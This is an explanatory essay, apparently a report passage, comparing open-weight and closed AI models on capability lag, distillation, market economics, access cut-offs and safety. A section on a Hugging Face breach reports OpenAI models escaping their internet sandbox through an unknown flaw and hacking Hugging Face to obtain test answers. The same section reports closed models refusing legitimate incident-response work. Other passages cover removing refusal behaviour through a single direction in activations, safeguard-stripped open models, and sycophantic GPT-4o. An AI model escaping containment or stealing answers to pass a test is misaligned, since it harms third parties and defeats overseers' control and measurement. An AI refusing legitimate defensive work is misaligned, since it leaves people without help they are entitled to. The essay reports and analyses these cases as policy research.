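Over a year, the difference between closed and open models grows from about 5 hours to 23 at the slower pace and from about 7 hours to 69 at the faster pace. thezvi made the same point about K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier open models "but the months are denser now".

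The lag may not stay constant. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate for the best public models is slightly faster than Mozilla's rate for open ones, in which case open models would not catch up. Mozilla also describes its calculation as simplified, and these estimates are too rough to show whether the gap is closing.

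### The models nobody outside can test

Developers of closed models don't make all of them publicly available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, scored 41%. Open models therefore looked closer to the frontier in comparisons that left out Mythos Preview.

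CAISI could at least test that model. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low because leading developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If a closed developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model 4.4 months behind the public frontier is 7.4 months behind the developer's private frontier. Outsiders rarely know how long that delay is, so they can say only that the full gap is larger than the public one.

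### What holds open models back and what helps them

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have far fewer chips than their American competitors. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Closed developers can also learn from the work of their many paying customers, and they don't publish their best data or methods.

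A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, yet its Ergo model was almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison. Companies with plenty of computing power may lack the necessary data or expertise, or may prefer not to give away their strongest models.

Companies that follow the leaders also need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0.

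Published research explains part of this, since developers can adopt one another's designs and training methods. Improving an existing model can also be faster than starting again. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from *post-training*, the training that follows the main run. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2.

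*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer moves ahead with an advance, such as models that reason through a problem before answering, and competitors then work out what it did and copy it. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new era. Three eras is a small sample for inferring a trend, but the cycles help explain why estimates made a few months apart can disagree, since the gap is larger just after a closed developer's advance than after others have copied it.

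### How much distillation contributes

A company can copy a closed model by distilling it, which saves the company from writing good training examples or finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Distillation doesn't supply the computing power to train the base model, and it can't teach skills that the closed model refuses to demonstrate.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The article also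 reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

Some of the test results fit the American view. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at building attacks. Closed models often refuse to write them, so a company that relied on distillation would have few examples to learn from. thezvi also considers K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. But training a model too narrowly for public tests would produce much the same pattern, even without distillation.

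K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by distillation alone. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models, and in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them, as Martin reports. Moonshot can hardly have collected many answers from Mythos 5 under those conditions, yet K3.1 Pro matched it at hacking within about four months. Moonshot may have distilled other closed models, but some of K3.1 Pro's skill must have come from elsewhere.

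Distillation very probably speeds up open developers, but nobody outside these companies can say by how much. A clear answer would require training the same model with and without its rivals' outputs and comparing the results. Blocking distillation would make the lag much longer if the American official is right, but only somewhat longer if the people close to the Chinese developers are right.

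## Does AI need open weights to thrive, or is paid access enough?

Paid access has been enough for many firms to start up and sell AI products. Open weights have lowered costs for some of these firms, but they matter more for research into how models work and for users who need continued access to a particular model. Whether open weights are necessary therefore depends on whether a thriving ecosystem must support that research and those users as well as commercial products.

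### What firms build on rented models

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to outside programs in March 2023, and a large industry has since grown around products built on other companies' models. Notion, which makes note and document software, built one of its features on Anthropic's Claude, according to Xu and colleagues. The coding assistant Cursor combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that SpaceX was buying the company for $60 billion. Anthropic alone reportedly has over 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

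Customers can adapt a closed model a good deal without its weights. They can write detailed instructions, give the model their own documents to search, and connect it to other software. Some developers also fine-tune their closed models on a customer's data and host the result, but the customer can't inspect the weights or take them elsewhere.

Taboga argues that most customers want a working service, and that the weights are only one part of it. Customers also need software that manages the model's work, access to current information, enough servers, and guarantees about security and support, none of which come with published weights. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity within days of launching Kimi K3 and had to stop accepting new subscribers. Banks and hospitals often also need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which they don't get by downloading the weights.

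A 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData is consistent with this. It found that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacles developers named most were computing costs (27%), security, privacy and compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said open models didn't perform well enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

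Paid access does less to support variety, because companies build for markets that pay. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a phone model that works without a signal, which an API can't do. A closed developer could sell a model that runs on phones, but would do so only if it expected enough customers. Local control and openness can differ, though, since the Māori project's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

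### How much people use each kind

OpenRouter, the marketplace where other hosts took most of Z.ai's traffic, records how many tokens each model handles. Taboga used its data to estimate weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
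| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Closed models lost most of their share in six months, even though their token use almost tripled. Open models gained most of that share. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts them at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of those eight.

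Shares of tokens overstate how much money open models earn. In mid-2025 a token from an open model cost about 16% as much as one from a closed model. If that ratio still held, a 69.1% share of tokens would bring in only about a quarter of the revenue:

0.691 × 0.16 ÷ (0.691 × 0.16 + 0.309) ≈ 0.26

OpenRouter's users also aren't typical. They chose a service built mainly to make switching between models easy, and in 2025 it handled less than 1% of the market. Large companies often buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider. A widely quoted estimate from late 2025, before most of the shift on OpenRouter, gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined 88% of companies' API use. It comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. An author at an open-model company has also cited it, but such companies have their own reasons to portray the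 market as concentrated. Neither OpenRouter's data nor Menlo's estimate includes models that people run on their own machines, nearly all of which are open. Hugging Face's large count of Qwen derivatives doesn't measure that use either, because it counts attempts to build on the models.

The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, according to a CNBC report that Taboga cites. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Lindy was running on a closed model before it switched, so it evidently didn't need open weights to get started. But a firm with thinner margins might not have survived long enough to switch.

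### Growing side by side

Taboga expects open and closed models to coexist, as open and closed software have done since the 1990s. He gives four reasons why free software didn't ruin the companies that sold software. Free components created extra demand, and closed companies used open code themselves. Open and closed software also often had different customers, because organisations with their own engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while most others wanted a finished product and someone to call when it failed. Finally, closed companies added services that a free program didn't include.

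AI has followed much of this pattern so far. Use of the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost 40-fold in the 18 months after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its first widely noticed reasoning model. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so cheaper models evidently didn't reduce demand for chips. OpenAI and Google now publish small open-weight models alongside their closed ones.

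This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of model must drive out the other. It is weaker evidence about whether open models are necessary, because the market has always had both kinds and nobody can observe how closed models would do alone. Taboga himself warns that the comparison with software is imperfect, since open models depend on companies' spending.

### What users could save, and what they would lose

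*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the economic value of open models. It matches OpenRouter's prices and daily usage from May to September 2025 with scores on four benchmarks. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science.

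Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that were both worse and more expensive than an open one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, got 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67% and cost $2.00, yet people used it far more. For each week of the summer, Nagle and Yue imagined that everyone using such a closed model moved to the better and cheaper open one:

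saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

Users would have saved 57% to 80% of their total spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and the method of choosing the replacement. The middle estimate was 70.6%. Applying that percentage to a total market of $35.1 billion in 2025 gives savings of $24.8 billion a year.

Two steps in the calculation are shaky. Nagle and Yue reached $35.1 billion by taking a Menlo Ventures estimate for the first half of the year and assuming exponential growth, which roughly quadrupled the estimate. They also had to assume that OpenRouter's customers were representative of all customers, which they call "a very strong assumption". They think this makes their figure too low, because OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to try open models.

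The larger problem is that Nagle and Yue can't separate good reasons for paying more from bad ones. Benchmarks miss qualities that customers may pay for, such as reliability, and leave out the cost of rebuilding a product around another model. But some buyers may not know about the alternatives, or may wrongly believe that a Chinese model running on their own servers sends data to China. If most of the reasons are good, much of the $24.8 billion couldn't be saved. The rise of open models on OpenRouter since then suggests that at least some customers had been overpaying.

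Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, which tests necessity more directly. They estimated what users of open models would pay if those models disappeared and everyone moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending across the market would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The increase is small because relatively few people used open models at the time, and closed developers already sold cheap small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

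On those numbers, doing without open models in 2025 would have had little direct cost. The loss would be larger now that people use them much more. The calculation also leaves out what others built by fine-tuning open models, and it assumes closed developers wouldn't raise prices once their open rivals were gone.

### Does the option of leaving keep prices down?

Many supporters take a middle position, in which closed models stay ahead but open ones give customers somewhere else to go. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, by the head of an AI insurance business, calls this an "exit right". A customer can benefit from it without ever leaving. The highest price a closed developer can charge a given customer is roughly

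cost of the open model + cost of switching + value of the closed model's extra quality

Suppose an open model would cost a company $20,000 a year to run, switching to it would cost the equivalent of $10,000 a year, and the closed model's better work is worth $30,000 a year. The company will pay up to $60,000 a year for the closed model. If a new open model halves the advantage in quality, the limit falls to $45,000. But if the better work is worth $500,000, as it might be to a company that designs drugs, the open model hardly limits the price.

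Open weights help keep a model's price low by letting companies compete to host it. When Nagle and Yue collected their data, 16 companies were offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 was available from five sources, all at the same price. DeepSeek still raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla, but customers could take the same weights to another host, which they can't do when a closed developer raises its price.

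It is harder to show that open models hold down the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think they probably do, but prices within each family of models barely moved during their five months of data, even as open models improved. Anthropic has since cut its top price by a fifth. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million tokens of input to the new model cost $8 instead of the earlier $10, and a million tokens of output cost $40 instead of $50. Pressure from Kimi may explain the cut, but so could lower running costs or competition from other closed models.

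Taboga's comparison from July 2026 shows how strong that last kind of competition already was. The final column gives the cost of running each model through the same large set of tests:

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
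| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest to test. Kimi K3 was cheaper than the strongest closed models, but by less than the difference in token prices, because it wrote about twice as much as a typical model. RedMonk puts K3 at roughly half the cost of Opus 4.8, but K3 cost only 35% less on these tests.

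Competition among closed developers can produce low prices without open weights, as long as enough of them keep competing. But a closed developer can raise its prices, merge with a competitor or shut down. Weights that people have already downloaded remain available whatever their developer does, so open models are a more dependable check on prices.

### Research that needs the weights

Through an API, researchers can measure what a model does, but they can't see or change the calculations that lead to its answers. Arditi and colleagues did both in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open models. While a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction,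 r, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each list h as the model worked:

h′ = h − (h · r)r

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment showed that this one direction helps cause refusals, which nobody could have established from the models' answers alone.

Developers of closed models can run such experiments on their own models and could let outsiders do the same, but they would decide who takes part and on what terms. Published weights also let others repeat a study years later. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that many published papers relied on. It kept Codex available to researchers only after they protested.

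The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that growing opposition to open models threatens both independent audits and researchers' access to training data. The concern about audits is well founded, but the one about training data applies only to fully open models, which are rare. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

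The claim that open weights are necessary holds up well for independent research. The newest or strongest models don't have to be open, since scientists can learn a lot from smaller ones, but they can't be sure that what they find in a small open model is also true of the most capable closed ones.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how customers can lose access to a closed model. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

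On June 12, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern, and argued that other available models could find the same flaws.

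On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models for testing. None of its commitments gives foreign customers a right to notice or appeal if the government imposes controls again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome an uneasy truce and notes that the government could step in again.

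The order alarmed politicians in several countries. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The episode showed how quickly a government can cut off access, but it showed little about how much harm a long interruption would do.

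Open models weren't much of a replacement either, and for most customers the best substitute was another closed model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as a reason not to rely on American models. The company's shares rose 33%. But GLM-5.2 was well behind Fable 5, and on CAISI's harder tests it was also behind Claude Opus 4.8, which customers could still use. Melious sells access to open models on European servers, yet its *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* admits that the company had nothing to offer anyone who needed exactly what had been shut down.

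Open weights would be worth much more if the United States cut off all its companies' models at once. The French AI and Digital Council points out that running American services in French data centres wouldn't prevent this. A company with its own copy of an open model and its own hardware could keep running it. But Europe has little of that hardware. Nolan cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing.

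Holding the weights also protects users less from their own government than from a supplier or a foreign government. In July the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, though it didn't go ahead. Law-abiding companies would have had to stop using those models even if they already held the weights.

Many businesses seem willing to take the risk. Birchall describes a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than control over where their AI comes from. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still choose cost and performance over control. He added that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until it happened.

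### Good enough for what?

RedMonk argues that open models need only be good enough for the work, even if they don't match the best closed ones. It sets the threshold at the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025, which it considers far more useful than anything before them. In its view, open models reached it in April or July 2026, depending on the definition. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, made a similar point to Nolan about Europe. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies an all-out race, and would rather see Europe build smaller and more efficient models.

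This is convincing for a task that doesn't change. A model that sorts customers' emails well today will still sort them well next year, whatever OpenAI releases. Other work is competitive. A bank defending its network needs to find flaws before attackers do, and if the attackers have a better model, last year's model may no longer be enough. Software companies face a milder version of this problem when their rivals' products run on stronger models.

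Small average gaps can also hide large differences in particular skills. In one test that Mozilla reports, models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* suggests that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive recent gains in closed models, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice.

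Two common arguments for open weights are therefore in tension. One is that open models are nearly as good as closed ones, so customers can switch cheaply. The other is that the best models have become essential infrastructure, so nobody should depend on a company or a foreign government for them. The more an ecosystem needs the most capable models, the less it benefits from open ones that trail by several months. If it doesn't need them, open models can handle most tasks, but so can any of several cheap closed ones. The main remaining reasons to insist on open weights are then research and control.

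Huang wants open models at the frontier, which would resolve the conflict. But a model is worth most to its developer when customers have no equal alternative, so that is when the developer loses most by giving away the weights.

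## Does outside scrutiny make open models safer, as is said of software?

Supporters of open models again draw on software to argue that openness makes AI safer. The principle is that if anyone can read a program, somebody will probably find a mistake in it before it does harm. The programmer Eric Raymond put it as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a line quoted in Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security*. The signatories of the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published write that open-source software proved "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may also depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

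Raymond's principle is hard to disprove, because its defenders can blame any long-lived bug on too few readers. A more useful question is whether publishing code attracts enough competent readers, and what they can do about the flaws they find.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between websites and their visitors. On New Year's Eve 2011, the researcher Robin Seggelmann added a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends another a short message and gets it back to keep an idle connection open. The message includes its own length, but Seggelmann's code didn't check that this length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. The colleague who reviewed the change also missed the error, and it went unnoticed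 for two years, according to CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think*.

*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) describes how two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta's team at Google discovered it on March 21, 2014, while reading the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on April 2 with a tool that sends malformed data to a running program. Only Google's method required open code, since testers can also send malformed data to closed software.

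The fix for Heartbleed took a few lines of code and was published on April 7, along with the flaw. Distributing it took much more work. Server operators had to install the new version and replace their security certificates, and users had to change their passwords, according to Communications of the ACM. Wheeler cites strong evidence that nobody had scanned widely for vulnerable servers before the announcement. But intruders did use Heartbleed to break into an American hospital company, affecting an estimated 4.5 million patients.

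OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time, although much of the internet relied on it. Several leading commercial tools for checking code would also have missed the Heartbleed flaw, because OpenSSL's code was too complicated for them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea that open code is inherently more secure. "What matters is that people really look", he wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014). Communications of the ACM said Heartbleed had confirmed the proverb that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. Both views fit the facts, since Google's team could read the code without asking permission, but for two years nobody had read that part carefully enough.

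### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a programmer's honest mistake. Ten years later, somebody deliberately added a *backdoor*, a hidden way in, to xz, an open-source compression tool that many Linux systems use. The backdoor affected ssh, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely.

The developer Andres Freund noticed that ssh logins on his test systems were using too much computing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra half-second to xz's code, which was interfering with the login check. He published his findings on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he remarked that he was not a security researcher.

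Reading the public code would probably not have exposed the backdoor. Most of it sat in the project's public folder disguised as test files, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download. The account that added the files had permission to change the project, and Freund thought its owner was probably involved rather than hacked. Openness also gave the attacker an opportunity, because open projects accept work from people their maintainers may never have met.

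Openness helped more after Freund noticed the symptom. He could compare the packaged release with the public source, and another developer extracted the malicious code for others to study. Within 40 minutes of his message, people on the same mailing list were discussing going back to versions before 5.6.0, the first release with the backdoor. Liguori (2024) warned them not to trust even older packages from the project's site, since the attacker could have altered those too. The Linux versions Debian, Fedora, Arch, Gentoo and Kali soon issued updates or warnings, according to Linux Compatible. Few stable systems had adopted the affected releases by then. If the backdoor had run faster, Freund might not have noticed it until many more had adopted them.

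### Repairing a model

People who installed the repaired OpenSSL or xz no longer had the flaw. Open-weight models are easy to test but much harder to repair.

Outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford on an open-weight model and examine its internal calculations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders can check the developer's claims and simulate attacks with the same tools real attackers would use. But as with the leap-year mistake, outsiders usually can't trace a fault to its cause without the training data.

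Developers can train a model not to show a fault, but this may only hide it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

| Stage | Heartbleed | xz backdoor | Harmful behaviour in an open-weight model | Harmful behaviour in a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Code review and automated testing | A developer looks into slow logins | Anyone can test the model and study its calculations | Users and testers can see only its answers |
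| Diagnosis | A missing check on length | Hidden code in the packaged release | Often impossible without the training data | Only the developer can search the training data |
| Repair | A few lines of code | Return to an earlier version | Further training, which may only hide the fault | Further training, or return to an earlier version |
| Distribution | Operators install the update and replace certificates | Linux distributors send out updates | Each user chooses whether to switch, and old copies still work | The developer switches everyone at once |

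*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last row. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month. But central control also lets a developer send a faulty update to all its users at once.

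Tse and colleagues warn that the many models and products built on one flawed open model could all fail in similar ways, and that nobody can make their developers adopt a fix. The admission is notable because Z.ai co-wrote the framework.

### Defects and misuse

"Safety" can mean that a model does what its user wants without harmful mistakes, or that it doesn't help a user who wants to do harm. Outside scrutiny works much better for the first kind of safety than for the second.

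Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model that sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Once a researcher reports the problem, the hospital has good reason to replace the model, just as server operators had good reason to repair OpenSSL. Outside testers can also find less obvious defects. Tse and colleagues point out that adapting a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and testers who notice this can warn other users.

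Releasing a safer version of a model doesn't stop a criminal from planning a cyberattack with the old one, as long as the old one still runs and does what the criminal wants. Nobel and colleagues call misuse an even bigger danger than faults in a model's design. They suggest that withholding the training data may even reduce misuse, because it makes a model harder to develop further.

Holding the weights also makes safeguards much easier to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, but that the few who are highly motivated are a concern. It adds that attackers may be able to study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Researchers who publish a software flaw also inform attackers, but the accompanying repair protects anyone who installs it.

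Misuse of this kind already happens. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but cautions that this doesn't prove the models are safe.

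### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

The July letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main answer is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams with open models could find and repair vulnerabilities. The letter also argues that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because criminals can breach or misuse those models, which can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

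Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in the company's statement. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He compared such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

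The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. In computing, a defender with a good model can find a flaw, repair it and distribute the fix worldwide within days. OpenSSL had a public fix 17 days after Google discovered its flaw. Protecting people from a disease is slower, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. If an attacker and a defender receive the same model on the same day, the defender has a reasonable chance in computing but a much worse one in biology.

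This comparison assumes that the model removes the attacker's main obstacle. RedMonk relays the objection that biological weapons involve large practical barriers that malicious software doesn't, so the danger may be overstated. An attacker needs more than instructions, and a model can't grow a virus by itself. Amodei's argument is therefore about what more capable models may make possible, and neither he nor the letter offers measurements of what current ones do. Amodei wants every model, open or closed, to be tested before release to settle the question.

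The letter's argument also shows only that defenders need access to capable models, which a closed developer willing to trust them could provide. An attack on Hugging Face in the same month showed what can happen when closed developers' safeguards don't allow defenders that access.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their internet access. Once online, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives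 us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and writes that they "refused a large part of that work".

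The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own computers, so the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log never left the company. AI analysis let the team finish in hours what would usually have taken days.

The case supports the letter in two ways. Defenders immediately needed a capable model that nobody else could switch off or restrict. The attack also came from closed models, so keeping weights private didn't prevent it. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the breach. If so, even OpenAI didn't notice for days that its closed models had failed.

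But GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack rather than prevent it. Opus and Fable failed because of how Anthropic had set their safeguards, not because they lacked ability. A closed developer can relax such safeguards for users it has vetted, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face. This helps only defenders who enrol before an attack, and it leaves them dependent on the developer's judgement. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, recommends that defenders prepare a model they can run themselves, but it also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

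GLM-5.2 processed attack commands without refusing, which would have been just as useful to a criminal. One investigation can't show how often open models help defenders compared with attackers, and it isn't relevant to Amodei's example of a virus. But it does give good reason to believe that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders when they most need help.

### Safeguards that survive release

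Filters and monitoring work only while a developer controls access to a model, so researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights themselves, mostly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. A simple program searched each document for words linked to dangerous biology. In one version, they discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

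The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to make such an attempt could prolong it at little extra cost, but they expect expert material to be harder to obtain than computing power.

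Filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work for specialised facts but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues mention that another team's attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the method probably matter a lot.

Filtering leaves everyone with the less knowledgeable model, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this by storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate part, or module, of the model. At each layer, the model computes

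output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is present and 0 if it is not. Text about viruses mainly changes the virus module, while general text trains the core. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. A developer could publish the weights without the virus module and give the full version to approved laboratories.

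The researchers built models with up to 5 billion weights. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the difference between having and lacking a module grew with model size. But some ability remained after removal. In an early test on children's stories, a model without the module for one topic handled that topic as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen those stories matched an ordinary model at 65%, so much of the remaining ability must have come from general knowledge of stories. Roland and colleagues tested recovery only against an attacker with little material, and they expect that an attacker with much more could regain part of the missing ability.

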